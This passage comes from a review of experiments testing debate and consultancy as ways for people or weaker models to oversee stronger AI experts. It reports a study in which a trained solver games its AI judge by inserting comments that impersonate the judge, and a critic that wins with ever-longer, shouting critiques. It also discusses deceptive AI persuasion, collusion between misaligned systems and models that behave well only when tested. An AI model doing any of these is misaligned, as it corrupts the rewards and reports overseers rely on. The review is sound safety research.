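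Obfuscated arguments did not cause significant trouble in these debates. This is consistent with the OpenAI results, because a question about a story usually depends on a few passages that a debater can quote, while a physics answer may depend on a long chain of reasoning. The favourable result therefore comes from questions on which the most serious known weakness of debate rarely appears. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk about this line of research, the speaker also warned that the human study covered only one kind of task.

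The dishonest debaters may also have overlooked winning strategies. Michael and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that finding such strategies may take far more practice than people can get, though training AI systems to debate might uncover them. People at OpenAI who spent months looking for ways to cheat kept finding them, but the NYU debaters spent their months trying to win individual debates and had no particular reason to look for a trick that would work every time.

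## What happened when AI systems took the expert's place?

Khan and colleagues point out that debate showed no benefit in the sessions Michael and colleagues ran with AI experts. Results improved with stronger models. In three later experiments, human judges were right nine or ten percentage points more often in debate than in assigned consultancy, although the newest experiment is too small to rule out no difference. In two other experiments, judges had an AI adviser that was usually right, and they did no better than if they had always believed it.

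### Stories hidden from the judge

Khan and colleagues ran their main experiment in the winter of 2023–24 with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model that later systems have overtaken. As in Michael and colleagues' study, the questions were about stories that the judge could not read, and software marked genuine quotations. Every session had three rounds and a 900-word limit, so a consultant had 300 words per round and each debater had 150. The 21 judges, recruited through the annotation company Pareto, made 953 judgments on 47 questions. They received no feedback after their training.

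Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate experiment with 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

In one version of each protocol, the judge asked the experts questions between rounds, and in the other the judge read a finished transcript. Debate beat consultancy in both versions (p = 0.048 with questions, p = 0.001 without), and judges of debates were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. Irving and Askell's informal trial had suggested that questions help. If they don't, a supervisor can save time by reading finished debates.

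The mistakes resembled those in the debates between people. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

Khan and colleagues tested whether the arguments add anything to the quotations, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone, because free text made it easier to defend the wrong answer. They gave human judges both quotations and arguments because that format is more natural to read, so nobody knows whether people would also have done better with quotations alone.

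### More persuasive debaters

A protocol that works with mediocre experts may fail once developers train experts to win. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument, 16 in the main experiment. A second model, without access to the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. Neither step required knowing which answer was correct.

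They then held a tournament and gave each debater an Elo rating, the system used for chess players. A debater rated E₁ should beat one rated E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions had a rating of 141, and the older GPT-3.5 had −60, so the formula gives GPT-4-Turbo a 76% chance of beating GPT-3.5.

Two copies of the same model debated each other before an AI judge. The judge found the right answer more often when the model had a higher rating. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The researchers suggest that the models already argued well for true answers, so choosing among many versions of an argument mainly improved the arguments for false answers. In debate, the extra skill helped the honest side more.

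The evidence from human judges is more limited. In 519 further judgments, people were less accurate when weaker models debated, which fits the pattern. But two of these models produced nearly the same results even though their ratings were 139 points apart, so a rating based on AI judges doesn't predict very well what persuades people. Persuasive debaters also quoted the story more accurately and at greater length. They were persuasive partly because they gave better evidence, so the result might not hold for a debater who becomes persuasive in some other way.

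### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about the COVID-19 pandemic, a subject on which far more people have opinions than on an obscure science fiction story. The researchers screened 650 candidates on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, and selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Judges decided whether specific claims were true, for instance that homemade cloth masks block bacterial and viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The experts were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources. The researchers also collected claims about climate change, but only AI judges saw those.

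The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each with three rounds in which they could ask questions. Accuracy started at nearly the same level in both, but rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancy. The final ten-point difference is statistically significant. Judges averaged 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies, so the judgments were not independent. Even with a correlation of 0.05 between judgments by the same person, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 17 points.

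Debate's advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, and the second figure is not statistically significant. The 10.5-point gap between the two advantages has a standard error of about 6, so it could be chance, and these results don't establish that debate works better for people with mainstream views.

In the consultancies, where judges heard only one expert's argument, the published figures imply that honest consultants raised judges' accuracy from 62% to 84%, while dishonest ones lowered it from 61% to 37%. Honest and dishonest consultants swayed judges by about the same amount, so a convincing argument was almost no evidence that the consultant was right.

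### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues wanted judges with weaker opinions and no expertise. Each participant first chose between two general statements, such as that someone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft or that no one has. They then chose between two specific ones, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it merely funded research and gave up. After a debate or consultancy about the specific statements, the participant chose again.

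In the main comparison, 92 people read a debate and 80 questioned a consultant.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.8%) |
| Average confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Average confidence after | 68% | 73% |

The gain in debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the small loss in consultancy was not. Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

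It doesn't follow that debate beat consultancy. A significant change in one group and none in the other can arise even when the two groups don't differ significantly, and Carro and colleagues report no direct test between these two. The difference in final accuracy is 57.6 − 48.8 = 8.9 points before rounding, and its standard error is

√(0.576 × 0.424/92 + 0.488 × 0.512/80) ≈ 0.076.

The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from −6 to 24 points. The data are compatible with anything from a small advantage for consultancy to a large one for debate.

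Debate looks better when the groups are compared by their gains, since the debate group improved by 19 points more than the consultancy group (interval about 2 to 36). But the debate group had started below chance, at 41%. If everyone in it had ignored the debate and tossed a coin for the second answer, its expected accuracy would still have risen by almost nine points, to 50%.

In the same study, another 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered alone before joining a group discussion. When they are combined with the original 92 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This improvement is unlikely to be due to luck, because the combined group of 324 started close to 50% and far more of its members corrected a mistake (58) than abandoned a right answer (25). The comparison with consultancy remains uncertain because only 80 people took part in the consultancy condition. Using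 all 324 debate judges, the difference in final accuracy is 10 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to 22.

The two groups differed in more than the number of experts. Debate judges read a finished text, while consultancy judges took part in a live chat. The researchers describe assigning people to subtopics at random, but don't mention random assignment to protocols. Participants earned an average of £16.93 an hour in debate and £11.48 in consultancy. Some received bonuses, and the researchers adjusted pay partly to get people to group sessions on time, but they mention no reward for a right answer. In induced value theory's terms, the payment was not salient, so participants had no reason to read carefully beyond their own curiosity or conscience.

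One rule may have favoured debate over consultancy. The researchers worried that both debaters would drift toward the truth, so they made each one argue from a general belief. A debater who denied the ban on supersonic flights had to maintain that reliable supersonic aircraft didn't exist, and in the published example the opponent replied with Concorde, which began passenger service in 1976. Without the rule, the dishonest debater would probably have admitted that Concorde flew and argued only about the law. Dishonest consultants had to follow the same rule, but they had no opponent to rebut them.

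### Keeping a right answer

Average accuracy can rise because judges correct their mistakes or because they stop abandoning right answers. Readers can use the published percentages to separate these two causes in the study by Carro and colleagues and for the mainstream judges in the study by Rahman and colleagues.

| | Right at first, wrong afterwards | Wrong at first, right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
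| Science claims, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Science claims, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) |

In both studies, debate corrected judges' mistakes no more often than consultancy did. Nearly all of debate's advantage came from judges who started with the correct answer and kept it. A dishonest consultant can talk such a judge out of the correct answer, whereas in debate an honest expert defends it. But an opponent can also make it harder for the honest expert to correct a mistaken judge. When an honest consultant disagreed with a mistaken judge about COVID-19, the judge switched to the correct answer 75% of the time, far more often than mistaken judges did in debate.

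This matters for questions beyond the judge's knowledge. If most judges start with the wrong answer, debate has few right answers to protect and may help less than these averages suggest. The pattern calls for caution, though, because the sceptics' changes of mind looked similar under both protocols.

### Three judges instead of one

If individual judges make different mistakes, a vote can cancel some of them out. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority was right in 31 groups before the debate and 45 afterwards (62.5%). Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the post-debate figure to 47 groups (65.3%), the best result in the study.

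Simple arithmetic predicts most of this. If three judges are independent and each is right 59% of the time, the majority is right with probability

0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 ≈ 0.63.

The further improvement from weighting came from two groups out of 72. The researchers didn't try voting on consultancies, so we can't tell from the 65.3% whether debate and voting work especially well together. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, confidence-weighted voting raised accuracy in debate from 88% to between 95% and 98%, and also helped in consultancy.

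Discussion was less useful. When 127 people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. A supervisor who wants several opinions should probably collect them separately and count them.

### An adviser who is usually right

In all of these comparisons, the consultant was wrong about half the time. People who use an AI system at work normally expect it to be right, and Recchia and colleagues designed two experiments around that expectation. In both, the model was right 75% of the time, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language.

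Such an adviser is hard to improve on. Let m be how often the model is right, a the share of its right answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of its wrong answers that the judge rejects. On a question with two answers, the judge is right with probability ma + (1 − m)b. This is higher than m only if

b / (1 − a) > m / (1 − m).

With m at 75%, the right-hand side is 3, so a judge who wrongly rejects 5% of the model's right answers must catch more than 15% of its wrong ones to be more accurate than accepting every answer. With m at 95%, the right-hand side is 19, so the same judge must catch more than 95%.

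In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, and each received £18.16. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, in effect a single-round debate. Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% afterwards, still below the model's own 75%. People who read the arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. In an exploratory analysis, which was not one of the main tests planned in advance, the arguments did help when the model was wrong. This resembles the protection that debate gave in the other studies.

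Half of the participants also knew of a possible £6 bonus. They would earn it if another copy of the model, imitating their way of asking questions, improved its accuracy by ten percentage points on 72 new questions. Nobody earned it, and knowing about it made no significant difference to accuracy. The bonus was a weak test of incentives because it depended on how well the model could imitate the participant, and a participant could answer all four questions correctly without earning it.

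The second experiment gave judges more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions from the model, such as what a particular Lojban verb means. The list didn't help, as people with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. Legal, medical and language experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful to a layperson.

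All participants earned $17.50 per question. The first 67 received nothing extra for accuracy, while the remaining 39 could earn another $15 for each right answer on 45 of the questions. This is one of the few times judges of AI experts have had a substantial financial reason to be right. Even so, both groups became more confident in the model's answers, including its wrong ones, after doing research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Someone who has read the model's answer may look for support and find it, because a wrong answer usually contains many true statements. The instructions changed along with the payment, and the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the two versions, so the experiment can't show how much the money mattered.

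Ten other people did the research without any AI and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the model's answers. Ten is a small group, but the comparison is uncomfortable because two sources that are each right about three-quarters of the time should do better together, unless they fail on the same questions or one relies on the other.

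These results contrast with a well-known 2022 experiment led by Bowman, in which people chatting with a model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on general knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The same pattern appeared in a replication. This could be because people simply answered what they already knew and otherwise believed the model.

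That strategy can produce impressive figures without any oversight. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, and a person knows the answer to 40% of them. If the person answers those and accepts the model's answers to the rest, they are right 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82% of the time, without catching any errors by checking an argument. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. This explanation is limited, because people may have talked longer when a question was hard, and the strategy doesn't account for the improvement that the 2022 experiment also found on reading questions.

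Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy by a modern leading model. The debate experiments described here all compared debate with assigned consultancy, so they don't fill that gap.

### AI judges behave differently

AI judges cost much less than people but often give different results. When Khan and colleagues replaced people with AI judges in the story debates, the judges were still more accurate with debate (76%) than with consultancy (54%), but less accurate than people in both. In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, a model judging debates was about as accurate as people (69.8% against 70.1%), and models told to imitate individual people with particular beliefs reached 78.5%.

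Carro and colleagues got mixed results. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models' training data probably already included the facts, so debate could add little. The accuracy of some small models also depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the true argument came first and 42% when it came second.

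To imitate mistaken people, the researchers also instructed models to hold a false general belief. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in this role fell from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. They prompted the models to judge from the assigned point of view but to change their minds if the reasons were strong enough. A model that keeps the false belief may just be following the first half of that instruction, which is a poor imitation of a stubborn person.

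Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for why debate helps some AI judges and not others. In their setup, a critic as strong as the proposer agrees or disagrees with the proposed solution. A weaker judge sees the whole problem, so the critic has no hidden text to reveal. The researchers tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The figures show how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1 compared with open consultancy.

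| Task | Expert and critic | Judge | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's objections instead of testing them. The critic's advantage and the judge's checking always occurred together, so we can't tell from five pairs which matters more. The stronger models were also in the pairs that improved, so general ability may explain part of the pattern.

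When the critic did help, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and did not reject noticeably more right ones. The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. This suggests that one good objection may be enough for tasks a judge can check.

The first condition should be easy to meet when a human judge faces a much more capable AI critic, but the second is more doubtful. Many of the freelancers became more confident in wrong answers even though they had 20 minutes, a search engine and, in some cases, $15 at stake.

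### The human studies side by side

The table lists the oversight experiments described so far that used human judges and measured accuracy. Only Parrish and colleagues and the second part of the freelancer experiment clearly paid judges for right answers.

| Study | Experts | Judges | Judges' pay | Expertise gap | Comparison | Judges right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 14 writers | 194 crowd workers | 15 cents per question, 40 more if right | 90 seconds with the story | Quotations and arguments against quotations alone | 71.7% against 73.3% |
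| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 10 writers | The more accurate half of 32 crowd workers | Bonus for accuracy, option to abstain | Up to 5 minutes with the story | The same | 72.2% against 74.8%; 64.7% against 66.7% with a stronger incentive to abstain |
| Michael and colleagues | People, from a group of 19 | The same 19 people | Hourly wage and leaderboards | Hidden story | Debate against assigned consultancy | 84% against 74% |
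| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 21 trained annotators | Recruited through Pareto | Hidden story | Debate against assigned consultancy | 88% against 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 68 people with known views | Recruited through Prolific | Reference sources on COVID-19 | Debate against assigned consultancy | 70.1% against 60.0% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | GPT-3.5 | 192 people | £18.16, possible £6 bonus for useful questioning | Specialist subjects | Chat with arguments for both answers against chat alone | 73% against 69%, no significant benefit |
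| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | GPT-4 | 106 freelancers | $17.50 per question; for 39 of them, $15 more if right | Specialist subjects, with online research | Model's answer with research questions against answer alone | 73% against 74% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 172 people | Average of £11 to £17 an hour, no reward for accuracy mentioned | Unfamiliar science | Debate against assigned consultancy | 57.6% against 48.8%, not significant |

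## What can such experiments say about systems more capable than people?

In every oversight experiment described so far, the experimenter knew the correct answers. Developers want to use the protocols on questions that no person can answer, with experts more capable than any person. Applying the results there requires assuming what Smith calls parallelism, which means that laboratory findings about people and institutions also hold outside the laboratory where similar conditions apply.

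Smith took the idea from the astronomer Harlow Shapley. Physicists work out the laws of motion and of gases in small experiments, and astronomers apply them to the stars. When Smith wrote, no observation had contradicted these laws. He gave two replies to critics who call economic experiments unrealistic. If the experiment tests a theory and the missing feature isn't part of that theory, the criticism applies just as much to the theory. And if no data from outside the laboratory suggest that people behave differently there, the criticism is speculation. A good test can also be very unlike everyday life. For example, astronomers used a solar eclipse, a rare but suitable event, to test whether gravity bends starlight.

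Neither reply helps much with debates between human experts. Debate is supposed to favour honesty when both debaters play well, so the theory depends on their skill. Data on stronger experts also now exist and show differences. The claim of "similar conditions" therefore has to be checked one condition at a time.

### What stays the same

Findings about the judge are the most likely to carry over to more capable systems, because reading speed, overconfidence and too much trust in one-sided evidence are traits of the judge, whoever the expert is. For example, a judge who doesn't ask what a student consultant left out probably won't ask when the consultant is a model.

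Even so, people may not be the judges. A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of words or word fragments, too many for a person to read during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about their work at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to supply the rewards while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. Experiments with human judges would then be better evidence of how well people might audit than of how well the AI judges might do.

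Failures carry over to more capable systems better than successes do, because any trick that lets a student defeat a protocol is also available to a stronger system, which may find others. But a failure is less informative if the honest expert caused it. In nearly half of the debates that judges got wrong in the study by Michael and colleagues, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and a more capable debater might have used it. Obfuscated arguments are a more worrying failure, because greater skill could help the dishonest side hide a flaw as much as it helps the honest side find one.

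### AI against champion debaters

Some AI systems are already more capable than people at persuasion by text. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

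The researchers selected skilled human persuaders and gave them strong incentives. They ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Both groups competed for prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. For each conversation, they earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effect relative to the AI's, so someone who moved people 60% as far as the AI did would get £9. The debaters chose the issues and earned £30 an hour for researching them.

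| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Paid preparation | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople from the tournament | £24 | Top prize £1,000, plus about £8 per conversation | None | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | Top prize £1,000, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 8 hours | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | £30 | Top prize £1,000, plus about £10 per conversation | 16 hours | 4.1 |
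| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | Top prize £1,000 | None | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's views, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they made about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness didn't improve significantly.

Restricting the AI had a much larger effect. It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the groups this number correlated closely with how persuasive the conversations were.

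Debate and consultancy experiments usually limit the length of each speech, which already removes part of this advantage, but a limit doesn't stop an expert from choosing a more convincing lie. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

### Attitudes and facts

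Changing someone's opinion of a policy differs from misleading a judge. A policy question has no official answer, so a ten-point change may be an improvement or a mistake. The people in these conversations lost nothing by agreeing, whereas a judge paid under a proper scoring rule earns less for accepting a false answer. The persuader could also make a strong case using only true claims, while an expert defending a false answer eventually has to hide or misrepresent something. Nobody argued the other side, so the setting resembles consultancy more than debate.

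We therefore can't calculate from the AI's lead in attitudes how many extra mistakes judges would make. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring such mistakes in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They recruited 1,242 people online, some to take a ten-question quiz and others to persuade the quiz takers. Each question had two possible answers, and a random draw decided whether the persuader should argue for the right or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. The AI persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version).

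| | Chose the promoted answer when it was right | Chose the promoted answer when it was wrong | Quiz accuracy, persuader promoting right answers | Quiz accuracy, persuader promoting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 85.1% | 35.4% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| AI persuader | 88.6% | 45.7% | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. Deceptive humans lowered that by 7.8 points and the deceptive AI by 15.1. Since persuaders promoted right and wrong answers about equally often, the quiz works like an assigned consultancy. Average accuracy across truthful and deceptive persuasion was 70.2% with human persuaders and 68.8% with the AI, so advice from either did not improve accuracy overall. An experimenter who used only people as consultants would have underestimated how often a model could mislead.

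The AI's advantage over the human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by roughly one point per question during the quiz, mostly because people became harder to mislead. A second model, DeepSeek v3, beat the human persuaders significantly only when promoting wrong answers. Both models are old by late 2026. The later contest with champion debaters suggests that newer models persuade better, but it can't show how much better they are at lying about facts.

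### Searching for a way to win

Training lets a model try far more arguments than a person could, and reinforces whatever works.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, measured what this search does to a judge. The researchers used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model judged each solution without seeing the official answer. It voted eight times on whether the solution was correct, and the share of favourable votes became the solver's reward. The researchers used the official answers only to measure reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task.

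With no opponent, the solver's accuracy rose, peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another participant. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

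In the debate version, a critic attacked each solution before the judge voted. If the solver received 0.75, the critic received 0.25. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. Training with the official answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Keeping the accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without official answers can't see when to stop training.

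But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though the critic still used bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge reject the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters. They acknowledge that a word limit may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error.

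Removing the judge's private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words weakened it. Letting the solver rebut the critique then improved results further, although it had made no difference with the stronger judge. Rebuttals also added nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues. Invented quotations and other bluffs also fooled the weakened judge.

Human debaters would probably have missed some of the tricks that training found, so a protocol can look safer in experiments with people than it is. In preliminary debates, however, a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver did no better than no critic. The benefit came from an opponent that kept adapting, so a single afternoon with inexperienced debaters could also fail to show it. A human judge would have become suspicious when every solution contained a message from "the judge", but this judge never learned. Brown-Cohen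 and Kenton nevertheless suspect that strong enough optimization will find flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent.

A smaller experiment had a less encouraging result. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long passages. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each is to be true. Guan and Hou report that the debates collapsed into uninformative or exploitative strategies.

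Their measurements show something closer to a failure to learn. The prover barely changed from its starting point, and the estimator's accuracy hovered around 60% without improving. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time. The main models had only one billion parameters, and an eight-billion-parameter version took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. Guan and Hou say they have not refuted the protocol. Their results show that specifying the right incentives doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to follow them, but they don't show whether larger models would.

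### A gap that quotation can't close

An honest expert's extra knowledge helps a supervisor only if the supervisor can be persuaded to accept it. In many of the human experiments, the expert could share some of that knowledge by quoting a text the judge couldn't see. The Google DeepMind experiment shows how hard it can be to pass on knowledge when there is nothing to quote. In a separate round of training, Kenton and colleagues used the official answers to set the critic's rewards, without showing them to the critic. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones accurately when rewarded for that, but made only slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or that its votes were too erratic for the critic to learn from.

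But the gap in ability between the judge and the solver was small in this experiment. The judge could solve 66.7% of the problems by itself, about eight percentage points below the best solver trained with debate. The two models also had similar designs and training data, and Kenton and colleagues warn that people overseeing superhuman AI may face different kinds of failure. They also say developers might use each generation of models to judge the next, which would keep each gap small.

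### Goals that come from training

Experts in deployment will get their goals from training rather than from pay or a prompt. Kenton and colleagues tested what happens when a prompt conflicts with the training rewards. They told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. With further training it ignored the instruction and reached about the same accuracy as before. A critic told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them because it was not rewarded for agreeing. Training may therefore remove goals that an experimenter sets in a prompt. The researchers call this a mild test, because a goal instilled by earlier training could be harder to remove.

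Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, make the necessary assumptions explicit. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead people with their own interests to produce it. In their version, the designer knows neither what the AI agent wants nor what it can do. Simplified, the agent chooses the action a that maximizes

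u(a, θ) + R(a, θ),

where θ is the true state of the world, u is the agent's own preference and R is the reward the designer attaches to the action.

In a laboratory, u might be a student's reluctance to lie and R a payment of a few dollars, which the experimenter makes large enough to outweigh u. Rewards for an AI agent cost the designer nothing and have no upper limit, so R could in principle outweigh any preference. This conclusion depends on the agent behaving as the formula describes, and Bergemann and colleagues give three ways to understand that claim.

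How far these experiments apply to more capable systems depends on what "preferences" means for an AI system. If preferences are whatever training has reinforced, a test on one version of a model may not apply after more training. If they are just a summary of consistent choices, an experimenter needs to show that the choices stay consistent, and Bergemann and colleagues caution that they can depend on the prompt. A third reading treats the theory's formula for preferences as a standard that strong systems will come to meet because incoherent ones lose out in competition. On that reading, tests on today's models can neither confirm nor refute what the theory implies for later ones.

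One of their examples shows why the choice of assumption matters. The right action is a number θ, equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the human's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and θ. A strong AI system, the actor, can see θ but wants the action to be higher by some bias. A weak AI monitor can detect the actor's bias but can't see θ, and has a bias of its own. Suppose the monitor wants the action to be 0.1 too high. It may have the power to approve the actor or impose an action of 0.5, to restrict the range of actions, or to set the actor's rewards. The formulas of Bergemann and colleagues give these average losses for the human:

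| Monitor's power | Actor has no bias | Actor's bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.090 |
| Restrict the range | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

When the monitor sets the rewards, the actor takes on the monitor's bias. This helps if the actor would otherwise be worse and hurts if it would have been accurate. Simple approval is best if the bias of 0.3 has a probability below about 9%. The monitor should restrict the range if the probability is between about 9% and 12%, and set the rewards if it is higher.

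If an experimenter ran this game with students and paid the actors to aim 0.3 too high, the results would show that the monitor should set the rewards. Paying the actors to be accurate would reverse the result. Both results would be correct for the goals the payments created, but a developer would need to know how likely a model is to be biased to choose between them. The experiment can't measure that probability, though it can test whether people in the monitor's place use their powers as the theory predicts.

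The model also leaves out agents that suspect they are being tested, which Bergemann and colleagues list as future work. A system that behaves well only in tests would appear to have harmless preferences. Debate has a similar weakness, since it gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that two already misaligned systems could easily collude to fool the judge, and they would rather train with debate before that tendency develops.

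### Fitting a trend

Since nobody can yet run the experiment that matters most, one option is to run a series of easier ones and extrapolate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had AI models of different strengths play an overseer or an opponent trying to escape oversight. In each game, they gave every model two Elo ratings, one for playing the overseer and one for playing the opponent. They used its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, as a rough measure of intelligence. They then modelled skill in a given role, s, as a function of general ability, g:

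- s = s₁ when g is below g₁, because the model can't play properly;
- s = s₁ + α(g − g₁) between g₁ and g₂, where α is the gain in skill per point of general ability;
- s = s₂ when g is above g₂, because the model already plays as well as anyone can.

A simple counting game with a known best strategy followed this pattern fairly well. The researchers also fitted trends to four oversight games and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated escape. Debate's lead is misleading because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time, while a random overseer would almost never win the other games.

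The main objection is that a trend can't show where it will stop holding. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time with experts at their own level, 85% when experts are 100 points stronger, and 80% at 200 points. Extending that line gives 70% at 400 points. If experts' skill at misleading stops improving at 250 points, accuracy will level off at 77.5%. If experts become able to construct obfuscated arguments at 300 points, accuracy may drop to 50%. The three measurements fit all of these outcomes equally well.

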